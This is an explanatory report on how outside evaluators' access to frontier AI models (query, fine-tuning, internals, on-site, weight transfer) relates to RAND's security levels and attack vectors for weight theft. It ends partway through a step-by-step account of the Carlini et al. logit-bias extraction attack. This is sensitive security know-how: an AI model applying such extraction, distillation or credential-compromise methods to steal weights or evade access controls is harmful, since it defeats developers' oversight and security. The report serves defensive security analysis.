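# Outside researcher access and the theft of AI model weights, by type of access and security level

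## How security levels and types of access are defined

The companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models usually keep them on their own servers. Customers reach such a model through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other programs send it requests and receive answers. Outside researchers who test models for dangerous capabilities, deceptive behaviour or weak safeguards may get more access. They may receive a version before its release, train it further on their own data, observe the computation inside it, or work in the company's offices. Each of these arrangements gives someone outside the company a way to reach the model, and a thief might use the same route to steal it.

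How serious that danger is depends on how strong the company's other defences are and what kind of access the outsider has. Different authors have built scales for each. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024) ranked attackers and defences after interviewing 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. RAND, a nonprofit research organisation in the United States, published the report (RAND, 2024). The two scales of access described below date from 2026.

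### Model weights and the case for guarding them

A trained language model consists largely of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. RAND uses "weights" for every parameter that a model learns. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own machines, without the developer's filters, monitoring or terms of use.

A developer has other secrets too, such as its code, its training data and the design of the model. RAND singles out the weights partly because a thief who has them doesn't need the computing power, data and algorithmic improvements that went into making the model. Reported training costs were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The thief needs only the model's architecture (the structure that exists before training begins, which the weights may reveal) and enough computing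 power to run the model, at an estimated cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or word fragments. These are 2024 estimates for models that newer ones have overtaken, but the exact prices hardly matter because making a model costs so much more than running a stolen one.

The other reason to focus on weights is that they are easier to guard than a model's architecture or training data. An engineer can memorise an architecture, and many colleagues need to know it. Training data often come from public websites or commercial brokers. The weights of a frontier model fill terabytes, so a developer has a better chance of noticing or blocking a copy. Most work with a model also does not require anyone to read the weights freely. A developer can instead provide a permitted interface, which is restricted software or hardware that lets authorised people use the weights without being able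 to copy them. Much of what follows about outside researchers depends on whether such an interface prevents copying.

Nevo and colleagues considered only the theft, copying or mimicry of weights. They excluded misuse of a legitimate API, tampering with a model, theft of code or data, and models whose weights are already public. A researcher who tricks a model into giving dangerous advice may do harm, but this does not count as theft under their definition.

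### Five attackers and five levels

Nevo and colleagues sorted attackers' operations into five categories of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, according to people, time, money and existing infrastructure. Each category includes the capacities of those below it. Each security level, SL1 to SL5, describes a system that can withstand attackers in the category with the same number.

| Attacker | Typical case | Rough ceiling of the operation | What the matching level promises |
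|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs | One person with some security expertise, several days, $1,000 | SL1 can likely thwart such attempts |
| OC2 | Professional opportunists | One broadly capable professional, several weeks, $10,000, personal attack tools | SL2 can likely thwart most of them |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or an insider with far fewer resources but significant access | SL3 can likely thwart them |
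| OC4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, a year, $10 million, state powers such as intercepting communications | SL4 can likely thwart most of them |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people with methods years ahead of public knowledge, several years, $1 billion | SL5 could plausibly claim to thwart most of them |

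The attacker's budget grows tenfold from OC1 to OC2 and from OC3 to OC4, but a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3 and from OC4 to OC5. The lower security levels require that a system "can likely thwart" the corresponding attacks, while SL5 requires only that someone could plausibly claim it does. In 2024, Nevo and colleagues thought that no developer could yet reach SL5, and they expected that reaching it would require help from the national security community.

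Each security level is defined by the attacker it stops. Each level also has a benchmark, a list of measures estimated to be the minimum for a system at that level. Each list includes all the measures from the levels below it. The benchmarks are not intended as a compliance standard, and a developer may reach the same protection by other means.

The external attackers in OC1, OC2 and OC3 start with no access to the organisation, and only the insiders in OC3 start with some. Nevo and colleagues put these insiders in the same category as crime syndicates because robust defence against either takes a comparable investment. They describe the insiders as people within the organisation, such as a disgruntled employee or a senior member of the research team. A visiting evaluator with a working account is not an employee but does start with some access. The closest fit is the OC3 insider, though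 this is an inference from the definitions, and how close the fit is depends on how much the account allows. The same applies to a criminal who steals the evaluator's password, since he gets the same access.

### Thirty-eight attack vectors in nine categories

An attack vector is a distinct way to get closer to a copy of the weights. Nevo and colleagues listed 38 of them. They included a vector if there was evidence that it had succeeded in a real attack on some digital system, if most of the experts who commented on it thought it was nascent but likely, or if several experts testified to real cases that are not public. The table gives one example from each of the nine categories, with its feasibility score for each attacker. The last column is this report's own application of their rule for assigning measures to levels, which the next part explains.

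| Category (number of vectors) | Example | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 | Enters at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code (4) | Exploiting a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to the vendor | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | SL2 |
| Compromising existing credentials (4) | Social engineering, such as deceptive emails | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | SL1 |
| Undermining the access control system (4) | Code vulnerabilities in that system | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | SL3 |
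| Bypassing the primary security system (3) | Additional, less secure copies of sensitive data | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | SL1 |
| AI-specific vectors (5) | Model distillation, which trains an imitation on the model's answers | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | SL3 |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks (3) | Side-channel attacks, which read secrets from physical traces such as emissions | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | SL4 |
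| Unauthorised physical access (7) | Malicious placement of portable devices | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | SL1 |
| Supply chain attacks (3) | Vendors with access to information | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | SL3 |
| Human intelligence (5) | Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 | SL3 |

These categories overlap in practice because a real theft usually combines several vectors. In one example from Nevo and colleagues, an attacker who compromises an employee's credentials could reset the counters that limit an ordinary API customer's queries, then distil the model through that customer's account. They also mention that third-party auditors, like employees, may have privileged access to internal networks, from which an attacker can start the next step. Their catalogue therefore includes the possible use of an outsider's account as one step in an attack, although it does not sort vectors by type of outside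 access.

### What a feasibility score means

Scores from 1 to 5 show an attack's chance of success. A 1 means up to 20 percent, a 2 means 20 to 40 percent, a 3 means 40 to 60 percent, a 4 means 60 to 80 percent, and a 5 means more than 80 percent. This is the probability for a single attacker of the given category making an attempt on a single arbitrary target. Where a category contains a wide mix of actors, as OC3 does, the score is for whichever of them is best at that particular attack. Nevo and colleagues describe the figures as a rounded "center of mass" of expert opinion in 2024, and they marked seven vectors, including all five AI-specific ones, as likely to change very rapidly.

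An attack succeeds if it directly contributes to the attacker's ability to steal the weights, even if the theft would take further steps. Running code on a company laptop with no useful permissions would not count, because it brings the attacker no nearer to the weights. The estimate also combines three conditions: the weakness must exist in the target, the attacker must be able to exploit it, and the attacker must be willing to do so given the cost and risk.

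Nevo and colleagues asked their experts to picture the target as an average technology company with only widely available protections, equivalent to the SL1 benchmark. If an attack vector consists of defeating a particular defence, such as breaking into tamper-resistant hardware, the experts had to assume that the defence was in place. A score of 5 for social engineering therefore reflects the attack's odds against a company that has done nothing special to stop it, not against a company at SL3.

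A score of 1 does not rule out a successful attack either. If an attack has a 10 percent chance of working, which is well inside the lowest band, ten attempts by attackers of that kind would succeed at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. This calculation makes the simplifying assumption that the attempts are independent. Nevo and colleagues make the same general point, and they estimate that a top cyber nation can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year.

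A measure against a given attack vector first appears at the lowest security level whose matching attacker scores above 1 on that vector. For example, side-channel attacks score 1 for OC1, OC2 and OC3 and 2 for OC4, so measures against them should first appear at SL4. The SL4 benchmark does contain the first protection against the simplest attacks on leaked emissions.

Under the rule, ten of the 38 vectors enter at SL1, five at SL2, fourteen at SL3, eight at SL4 and one, a military takeover, at SL5. Nevo and colleagues do not print this distribution. The most vectors enter at SL3, the level at which insiders first appear. Nevo and colleagues write that eight vectors are infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for more capable attackers. By their printed scores, the number is nine, or eight without the military takeover.

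The authors used the rule as a guide for the benchmarks but adjusted the lists in several rounds with their experts, who also considered how measures interact and how many independent layers of defence a level needs. For instance, additional copies of sensitive data score 2 even for amateurs. Under the rule, this requires a measure at SL1, but the first measure in the benchmark overview that mentions copies of the weights is at SL2. A level derived from the scores alone is therefore a first estimate that needs to be checked against the benchmark itself.

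### Where a model needs protection, and what outsiders may do with it

Nevo and colleagues considered five environments in which a developer has to protect a model: training, research, internal deployment for the organisation's own use, public API deployment, and on-premises deployment. In the research environment, staff work with large trained models, for example by fine-tuning them (training them further on new data). The last two environments already include outsiders. Public API deployment covers ordinary querying, fine-tuning by customers, and the output of token likelihoods (how probable the model considered each word fragment). In on-premises deployment, a separate organisation runs the model independently. These environments describe where a model runs, and a researcher's access may span more than one of them.

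A scale built for evaluators comes from Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They wanted to give meaning to the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which asks companies to grant outside evaluators "appropriate" access without saying what that is. Their three access levels combine access to the model with information about it and with time to study it:

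- **AL1** is black-box access, in which the evaluator sends inputs and sees outputs. It also covers versions of the model from various points in training, versions without training to refuse harmful requests, the model's written reasoning, and the ability to switch off the safety filters around it.
- **AL2**, or grey-box access, adds fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, control over how the model picks its next token, the log-probabilities of output tokens, and the responses of the safety filters.
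- **AL3**, or white-box access, adds full access to activations (the intermediate values that the model computes), gradients (signals that show how a change in each parameter would alter the result) and logits (the raw scores for every possible next token). It also adds fine-tuning with a loss function of the evaluator's choosing, which means that the evaluator sets the goal towards which training pushes the model.

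Evaluators get at least 20 business days at AL1 and AL2, and more at AL3. Charnock and colleagues do not include a copy of the weights at any level. They suggest that a developer can offer white-box methods through an API while keeping the parameters on its servers. When they wrote, they knew of no outside evaluator who had piloted white-box access on a closed model.

The other scale sorts access by what the evaluator touches. It comes from a taskforce of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, which brought evaluators, AI companies and security specialists together in three workshops with funding from Google. The taskforce's report, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), distinguishes seven types of access: query and inference; reading model internals; writing to model internals;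 configuration, such as the standing instructions that precede every conversation; training and evaluation data; environment and scaffolding, meaning the tools, network connections and credentials around the model; and the computing infrastructure on which the model runs. The executive summary refers to six types, and the risk matrix has eight rows because it separates training data from evaluation data. The matrix also rates the severity of most combinations of access and risk.

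Hurel and colleagues use the labels AL1 to AL3 from Charnock and colleagues, but define them somewhat differently. Their AL3 includes full read and write access to the weights. This difference matters for theft because a researcher who can read activations through an interface has some data about the model, whereas one who can read all the weights without restriction could copy them. Two people could therefore agree that an evaluator should have "AL3 access" but mean arrangements with very different security risks.

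### Five access tiers

To compare access with security levels, this report divides access into five tiers by how close an outsider gets to the weights: query, fine-tuning, internals, on-site and weight transfer. The table sets these tiers against the published scales. The placement is an inference from the published lists, and neither RAND nor the researchers who developed the two access scales have endorsed it.

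| Tier | What the outsider can do | Charnock and colleagues | Hurel and colleagues | RAND's environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | Send inputs through an API and receive outputs, in some cases with token likelihoods | AL1, with log-probabilities and sampling control from AL2 | Query and inference | Public API deployment |
| Fine-tuning | Have the model trained further on the outsider's data or with the outsider's code | AL2; custom loss functions fall under AL3 | Writing to model internals, in part | Public API deployment or research environment |
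| Internals | Read or change activations, gradients and the like while the developer keeps the weights | AL3 | Reading and writing internals, short of copying the weights | Research environment, as the nearest match |
| On-site | Work in the developer's premises or on its internal systems | No equivalent | Computing infrastructure, in part | Research environment or internal deployment |
| Weight transfer | Hold a separate copy of the weights | Not listed | Reading weights, at its limit | On-premises deployment |

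Some of these matches are looser than others. Public API deployment fits the query tier well and explicitly includes customer fine-tuning. No environment closely matches internals access, because RAND did not treat outside interpretability research (the study of how a model computes its answers) as a separate case. On-premises deployment matches weight transfer only in that a separate organisation runs the model. That organisation might receive the weights inside locked hardware it cannot open, rather than as a file.

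Query, fine-tuning and internals describe what someone does with a model, while on-site access describes where the person is and which systems are within reach, so the five tiers should not be read as a ranking from least to most access. A visitor to the developer's offices may only type prompts. Charnock and colleagues even mention on-site evaluation as one way to reduce the risks of deep access. A research project can combine tiers, each of which then needs its own assessment.

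The tiers leave out documents about a model and the length of access, both of which the published scales include. Documents can help an attacker, but they are not a route to the weights unless they describe the defences. Omitting the length of access is a bigger problem, because six months of queries yield more material for imitating the model than a week does. The assessment of the tier concerned therefore has to account for how long access lasts.

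### How a tier can change an attack vector

A tier can relate to a vector in three ways, none of which the published frameworks define. It **opens** a vector if an attacker could not use the vector at all before the developer granted the access. It **widens** a vector if the vector already existed and the access makes it easier, more productive or available against more targets. Otherwise, it leaves the vector **unchanged**.

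Whether researcher access opens a vector or only widens it depends on what the developer was already doing, so the baseline has to be explicit each time. Distillation, for example, requires a large number of the model's answers. If a model is unreleased and nobody outside the company can query it, giving researchers an API opens distillation to outsiders. If the model already serves millions of customers, the researchers' accounts can at most widen it, perhaps because they have higher limits or show token likelihoods that customers do not see. Every company already has staff who can be deceived, so new accounts for outside researchers can only widen social engineering, by adding more people to deceive. Researchers sending prompts remotely do not change how feasible a military takeover of the data centre is.

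"Unchanged" does not mean harmless. The vector may be wide open already. It only means that the access is not to blame for it.

### The binding weakness

Nevo and colleagues observe that different attack vectors can often act as independent paths to the weights. In their example, a thief can still take the weights from a less secure extra copy, even though the system is otherwise comprehensively secured. Extra spending against malicious code does not make up for a gap in physical security. This suggests a definition of when one form of access is the weak point. Nevo and colleagues do not state one, and the formal version below is derived from their remark.

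Call any sequence of steps that ends with a copy of the weights a path. Let L(p) be the highest level n such that path p is closed to an attacker of capacity OCn and to all weaker ones, with 0 for a path that is open even to amateurs. A thief needs only one open path, so the level S of the whole system is the lowest value among its paths:

S = min L(p), taken over all paths p

A system's security level is that of its weakest path. Each path's level is set by its strongest step, because the attacker has to complete every step. If stealing a password would defeat a system at SL2 but getting the data past an output limit takes an OC5 attacker, the path is at level 4.

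Now take an access tier T, and let L(T) be the lowest level among the paths that run through it. The tier is the **binding weakness** at level n if

L(T) < n, while L(p) ≥ n for every path p that does not run through T

An access tier binds at level n if it keeps the system below n when all the system's other defences would reach n. If a tier only widens an existing attack vector, that vector counts as two paths, one that uses the new access and one that exists without it. The second belongs with the other paths, so if the tier binds at n, withdrawing the access would bring the system up to n.

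The feasibility scores limit the security levels at which a vector can bind. A vector that enters at SL4 scores 1 for OC1 to OC3, so even a developer with only basic defences against it would be at level 3 on that path. An arrangement that opened only a side-channel attack could therefore bind at SL4 or SL5, but not at SL3. This reasoning takes the scores at face value, but the experts did not consider an attacker who already has a researcher's access. It can therefore place a path at too high a level, and the details of each tier have to correct for that.

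The levels in this example of the definition are invented. A developer faces three ordinary paths to the theft of its model weights, and it also lets outside researchers fine-tune the model.

| Path | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion over the network | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Bribed employee | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Theft of hardware | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Outside fine-tuning | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Level of the system | 2 | 3 | 3 |
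| Fine-tuning binds at | SL3 | no level | SL4 |

In case A, the fine-tuning service reaches only level 2, while everything else reaches at least level 3. The service is the binding weakness at SL3, and the developer would raise the system by a whole level by repairing it or shutting it down. It is not the binding weakness at SL4, because network intrusion and bribery would keep the system below SL4 anyway. In case B, the developer has repaired the service to level 3. An OC4 attacker could still get through it but could get in over the network just as well, so shutting researchers out would not raise the system's level. In case C, the developer has improved its network security and its protection against bribery but left the fine-tuning service as it was in case B, so the service is now the binding weakness at SL4.

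Two tiers can tie. Suppose the developer in case C also offers query access, and a path through it also stops at level 3. By the definition, neither tier binds any longer, because each leaves another path that fails to reach SL4. Closing either one alone would change nothing, so the developer would have to deal with both. It then makes sense to treat the two tiers as one and say that they bind together.

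Taking the minimum also simplifies what are really probabilities. If several paths each give an attacker a modest chance, the combined chance is larger, so the system is somewhat weaker than its weakest path. However, a path with several moderately hard steps is harder to complete than its hardest step alone. The published scores are not enough to determine how far these two errors offset each other.

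## Whether outside access endangers the weights: the main views

Published views differ on whether an access tier would give a thief the easiest path to the weights. Several researchers who study evaluations think developers can make even deep access safe enough. Some of the security experts RAND interviewed think weights cannot be secure until very few people can reach them. A third view, which builds on a remark in RAND's report, is that the risk comes from the interface through which someone uses the weights, regardless of how deep the research is or who employs the researcher.

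### Deeper access as a manageable risk

Stephen Casper and colleagues argue for deeper access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), concluding that rigorous audits may need access to a model's internals and information about its training and safety filters. As Hurel and colleagues summarise the argument, a tester who sees only outputs can try a limited number of inputs and may choose them in a biased way. The tester may also misjudge what caused an answer, because outputs alone reveal little about the model's design.

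Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, compare black-box testing of general-purpose AI (GPAI) to asking a machine whether it is safe, or to doing biology without a microscope. A model may behave differently across applications, so black-box testing cannot capture everything it might do. They argue that an evaluator who inspects the model's activations may find a harmful capability that never appeared in its outputs.

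Charnock and colleagues expect shallow access to make evaluators miss some dangers and overstate others. If evaluators miss a dangerous capability, the developer may release the model relying on their result. Evaluators may also overstate a danger because they had no time to repeat their tests. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025.

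None of these authors denies that access carries risk. Charnock and colleagues list weight theft among the dangers of deeper access. They also warn that an evaluator might work out a model's size from token likelihoods, learn the weak points of its safety filters, or carry know-how from one company to the next. However, they consider leaks by evaluators unlikely and think safeguards can probably manage the risks. A developer could keep the weights behind an API, issue accounts that expire automatically, divide sensitive duties between people, and ban wireless connections on visitors' devices. It could also screen evaluators, escort them on site, and have them sign non-disclosure agreements. Auditors in other industries already work under such rules.

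The comparison with other industries has limits, because an escort or a non-disclosure agreement restrains a dishonest auditor but does little against an intelligence service that has taken over an honest auditor's laptop. Charnock and colleagues also point out that companies often commission outside assessments that no law requires, and they take this as a sign that the benefits might outweigh the risks. But evaluators often had only black-box access in these assessments, so a company's willingness to commission them doesn't show that it would find deeper access worth the extra risk.

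Some of the technical safeguards were also unproven when these authors recommended them, so the claim that deep access is manageable is partly a forecast. Tlaie and Farrell preferred evaluations on the developer's premises, where the developer has full control over access. But they thought legal and geopolitical obstacles ruled this out as a general scheme at the time, because no international authority oversaw AI and states would fear espionage. That left voluntary visits and remote evaluation. For remote work, they placed most hope in secure hardware, but did not know whether it could handle models with billions of parameters. They judged that homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on data that stay encrypted, was far from ready for modern language models. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues still thought that privacy-preserving tools would need to become more efficient and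 less burdensome before developers could rely on them at scale.

The RUSI taskforce reached a similar position from the security side. The first recommendation in Hurel and colleagues' published summary is "Do not let security concerns impede safety-critical evaluation", but the taskforce also says that evaluators should request only the access a particular test requires and lose it when the test ends. To guard against theft, it recommends that the developer provide technical controls, such as secure hardware and environments from which nobody can export data. Developer and evaluator would share responsibility for screening staff, reviewing session logs and destroying data afterwards.

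The agreement among these sources is weaker evidence than it looks, because Casper and Tlaie both co-wrote Charnock's paper. The RUSI taskforce is more independent, although it took its access levels from that paper.

### Fewer people and fewer paths

A system's attack surface is the set of points where an attacker could try to enter it. RAND describes aggressive reduction of the attack surface as the key theme of SL3, and quotes the security researcher Mark Dowd's remark that, with a persistent attacker, "the attack surface is the vulnerability". At SL3, the defender has to assume that attackers have unexpected access or abilities. They may be insiders, know of unpublished software flaws, or have spent longer studying the system than the people who built it. The defender cannot count on finding every flaw first, so it makes sense to remove whatever the system can do without.

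A person authorised to access the weights may steal them, or someone else may steal that person's password or take over their computer. RAND therefore considers reducing the number of authorised people critical to protecting the weights from both insiders and outsiders who pose as insiders.

The experts RAND interviewed disagreed particularly about how few people should have access to the weights. Some strongly asserted that weights cannot be secure unless a developer cuts that number aggressively, for example to the low tens. Others said such a cut was unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND does not identify the people on either side. Fourteen of the 32 interviewees worked at frontier AI companies, eight of them as senior security staff, so the dispute was not necessarily between security specialists and AI developers.

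RAND's SL3 benchmark limits how many people may have each kind of access to the weights. At most 100 people may run arbitrary code on the weights with a cap on the output, 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and 20 may make copies. No third-party service may have access to the weights. The limits do not mention visiting evaluators, but an evaluator who needed one of these kinds of access would presumably take up one of the places. If a developer allowed 30 people in total, five evaluators would take up a sixth of the places. The benchmark leaves ordinary querying open to the public.

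Hurel and colleagues describe two incidents that support the worry about trusted outsiders. In August 2025, Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported that attackers had stolen access tokens from Drift, a chatbot made by Salesloft, and used them to take large volumes of customer records from companies that had connected Drift to their Salesforce accounts. The incident did not involve model weights, but an evaluator's stolen credentials could expose a developer in the same way. In the other incident, Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and the weights then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. This was a real loss of weights following outside access, but Meta had given researchers the model itself, so the case is weak evidence about researchers who work through an interface.

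Developers restrict access partly because they fear losing intellectual property, having rivals reverse-engineer their models, and letting an attacker tamper with a model or its data, according to Hurel and colleagues' summary after workshops that included frontier companies. Some companies have given outsiders almost no access to unreleased models. Charnock and colleagues mention motives other than security, such as the staff time that safeguards and supervision require and the possibility that long evaluations will interfere with release schedules. A developer's refusal is therefore poor evidence that the access would have endangered the weights.

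### The interface as the source of risk

RAND's experts were arguing about a trade-off between security and productivity. Authorising more people lets more work get done, but it also gives a thief more opportunities. RAND observes that developers can ease this trade-off significantly with more constrained and secure interfaces. If people can use the weights without being able to copy them, adding another user weakens security less.

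The same reasoning applies to outside researchers. Under the SL3 benchmark, even authorised staff must use a permitted interface and may not read the weights directly where they could copy them. An employee with unrestricted read access would then be a greater danger than an outsider who can only request particular activations, even if the outsider's research goes deeper into the model. This comparison is an inference from RAND's benchmark; RAND's own remark was about authorised users in general.

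Tlaie and Farrell distinguish how deeply an evaluator can study a model from whether the evaluator can copy it. Full white-box access gives an evaluator everything, including the parameters, while "de facto white-box" access lets the evaluator run arbitrary processes on the system indirectly, without copying the parameters. They treat secure evaluation as a problem of information flow, in which only the authorised recipient should receive information, and only what is required. A developer taking this approach would ask what data can leave the system before asking how sophisticated the experiment is.

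RAND's limits on how many people may have access fit this position better than they first appear to, because they allow fewer people as the interface becomes freer. The public may query the model, up to 100 people may run code with restricted output, and up to 20 may copy the weights. People who want fewer authorised users and people who want better interfaces could both accept that rule but disagree about the numbers.

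Judging access by the interface, without regard to the user's employer, has two difficulties. First, a developer can manage its employees' computers and monitor its own network, but it has less control over an evaluation organisation's security. Hurel and colleagues therefore suggest assessing an evaluator's security before granting access. Second, the approach depends on building an interface that researchers can use. RAND notes that many existing workflows, including popular software for interpretability research, require full access to the weights and are not compatible with any of the interfaces it suggests. Its experts also argued heatedly over limits on output. Some considered them an extremely useful protection that did little harm to legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and severely harmful to that work.

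### What the published ratings cover

Hurel and colleagues rated the danger of each type of access in their Access–Risk Matrix. The taskforce held three online workshops from October to December 2025, and 39 experts contributed through these or individual consultations. Members and other specialists reviewed drafts in early 2026. Google funded the project, and Hurel and colleagues state that their views are not necessarily Google's. Frontier developers took part, which brought in knowledge that outsiders lack but also let companies with a stake in access rules help shape the ratings. The study covers closed models and independent evaluators, not open models or government regulators.

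A HIGH rating means the access is a primary mechanism for amplifying a threat, and the attack would be significantly harder without it. MED means the access meaningfully helps but is not the primary mechanism. LOW means its contribution is indirect or limited. The table gives the ratings for model theft and for two other risks that could contribute to a theft.

| Type of access | Model theft | How the theft might work | Compromised credentials | Access that continues after it should end |
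|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query and inference | MED | Distillation through systematic queries | MED | MED |
| Reading internals | HIGH | Direct copying of the weights | MED | Not rated |
| Writing internals | MED | Copying the weights with safety training removed | MED | HIGH |
| Computing infrastructure | MED | Side-channel attacks on the machines running the model | HIGH | HIGH |

The matrix has no theft rating for access to configuration, training data, evaluation data, or environment and scaffolding. Hurel and colleagues consider write access to a model's internals the most dangerous type overall, because someone who can alter a model can insert a backdoor or remove its safeguards. For theft alone, read access to internals has the highest rating.

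That HIGH rating is for reading internals, a row that covers activations and architecture as well as the weights. But the theft mechanism given is direct copying, which requires access to the weights. The matrix therefore has no separate theft rating for the kind of access that Charnock and colleagues want developers to provide.

A missing rating in Hurel and colleagues' report does not prove that a type of access is safe. Environment and scaffolding access, for example, has no rating for compromised credentials, although the report lists that risk for it elsewhere. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative and expect them to change with context and new evidence.

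The ratings also do not correspond to RAND's security levels. Hurel and colleagues cite RAND's catalogue of attacks, but they rate how much a type of access contributes to a threat, not which attacker could succeed against which defences. They rate both query access and infrastructure access MED for theft. On RAND's scores, however, protection against distillation first appears at SL3 and protection against side-channel attacks only at SL4, so a developer cannot tell from a MED rating alone which level to worry about.

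Tlaie and Farrell come closer to a mapping by placing threats to remote evaluation on RAND's scale of attackers. Of their twelve scenarios, four are at OC1, three at OC2, one at OC3, two at OC4 and two at OC5. In one OC1 scenario, someone accidentally posts an access key publicly. In one OC2 scenario, deceptive emails trick evaluators into revealing their passwords. In one OC5 scenario, a state infiltrates the evaluator's infrastructure to steal the weights. Tlaie and Farrell also rate how far each scenario depends on someone intending harm.

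More than half of these scenarios require an attacker no more capable than a professional opportunist, and some begin with an ordinary mistake. This gives some support to the view that the risk is manageable, since automatic expiry and better credential handling are familiar measures. It also supports the case for authorising fewer people, because every additional person can make such a mistake.

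Tlaie and Farrell's placements do not always match RAND's. They put a malicious contractor at OC1 because of the contractor's limited resources, whereas RAND puts insiders at OC3. They also put side-channel attacks at OC5 rather than OC4. Their scenarios cover remote evaluation in general, without separating a researcher who sends prompts from one who reads gradients. The scenarios indicate who might attack an evaluation, but not the security level at which a particular type of access would become the weakest point.

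### Questions that divide the views

Experts disagree about how much each type of access reveals, even black-box access, which only lets researchers query the model. Charnock and colleagues think black-box access preserves strong security guarantees, while the RUSI taskforce rates it medium for theft. RAND's experts largely agreed that the feasibility of AI-specific attacks, including distillation, was very uncertain. A developer can offer deep access through a suitable interface if outputs, activations and gradients reveal little that helps a thief, but the interface has to limit the total amount disclosed if small disclosures add up to a useful copy over time.

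**Can interfaces withstand state attackers?** RAND's experts agreed much more about what criminals and amateurs can do than about what states can do. Expert opinion on the highest levels ranged from the view that the SL3 benchmark would stop every attacker to the view that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. At SL4, RAND no longer trusts software or general-purpose hardware at critical points, and its benchmark requires specialised hardware for every external interface.

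These views lead to different policies on access. Someone who trusts the SL3 benchmark can admit more researchers through a software interface. If nothing can seriously hinder an OC5 operation, limiting the number of users will not protect the weights from one. A limit in the low tens of users makes most sense on the intermediate assumption that states can defeat an interface but usually need to compromise one of its users first.

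How much outside access adds to the risk of theft depends on how secure the developer already is. RAND's SL2 benchmark allows the full relevant development team to access sensitive assets and does not address insider threats, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. If a developer at SL2 gives a few evaluators the same permissions and protections as its staff, excluding the evaluators will not bring it to SL3, because its employees still provide similar paths to the weights. But if a developer has restricted its staff to permitted interfaces and closed its other paths to OC3 attackers, an evaluator's account that bypasses those interfaces could be the only thing keeping it below SL3.

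## What query access exposes

A researcher with query access sends prompts to the developer's server and receives answers, but not the weights. A thief who gains access to the researcher's account can study the answers for clues to the weights, train an imitation model on the answers, or attack the software that produces them. RAND's catalogue lists attack vectors for each of these methods and for stealing the account.

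Customers already have query access to released models, but a researcher's account may provide more. It may give access to an unreleased model. It may show the probability of each token, or the raw chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before its answer, which customers may see only in summary). Hurel and colleagues list both among the data that query access can include. The account may also bypass the filters that block harmful requests, and allow more queries per day. Each of these differences matters only for some attack vectors.

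### Working back from answers to weights

Every answer depends on the weights, so in principle enough answers could reveal them. RAND calls this model extraction. The experts it interviewed gave opinions of its difficulty ranging from very easy to obviously infeasible. One reason to take it seriously is a precedent from mobile phones. The GSM standard's original authentication algorithm was meant to keep a secret key hidden, but attackers could recover the key by running the algorithm repeatedly. But a phone's key is tiny compared with a language model, so the precedent is weak evidence of how much of a model an attacker could recover.

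*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known result on commercial language models. The method shows exactly what output scores reveal about a model. The result is now mainly of historical interest, since OpenAI had already deprecated three of the five attacked models before publication.

A language model chooses its next token from a fixed vocabulary. It first condenses the prompt into a hidden state, a list of *h* numbers, where *h* is the model's hidden dimension. Its final layer then turns the hidden state into one score, or logit, for each of the *l* tokens in the vocabulary:

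z = W · g(p)

Here p is the prompt, g(p) the hidden state, W the final layer's weight matrix, and z the list of scores. A last step converts the scores into probabilities. The hidden dimension is much smaller than the vocabulary. Meta's LLaMA models, for example, have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and hidden dimensions between 4,096 and 8,192.

Suppose a model has three tokens and a hidden state of two numbers, a and b, and always scores the tokens a, b and a + b. Someone who sees only the scores will soon notice that the third is always the sum of the other two. The three scores therefore always lie on a two-dimensional plane, which reveals that the hidden state has only two numbers.

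The real attack works the same way. The attacker sends many random prompts and stacks the lists of scores that come back into a matrix Q. Because every list is W times some hidden state, Q can contain at most *h* independent directions. Once the attacker has sent more than *h* prompts, every new list is a combination of earlier ones. Rounding errors make this slightly inexact, so the attacker uses a singular value decomposition, which sorts the directions by size, and looks for the point where the sizes suddenly drop. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a hidden dimension of 2,048, the number of significant directions stopped growing at 2,048 no matter how many prompts Carlini and colleagues sent.

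The decomposition also gives the attacker most of the final layer itself. It yields a matrix equal to W · G, where G is an unknown *h* × *h* matrix. No number of queries can determine G, because a model with final layer W · G and hidden state G⁻¹ · g(p) would give exactly the same scores:

(W · G) · (G⁻¹ · g(p)) = W · g(p)

Carlini and colleagues tested their method on six open models, whose hidden dimensions are known. For five of them, their estimate was off by at most one. For GPT-2 Small, they found 757 instead of 768. They traced the difference to the model, which effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

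No commercial API they knew of showed the full list of scores. Some showed the log-probabilities of the five likeliest tokens, and let users add a bias to the score of any token they chose. This was enough. The attacker takes the likeliest token R as a reference and adds a large bias B to some other token i, which pushes it into the top five. The API then returns

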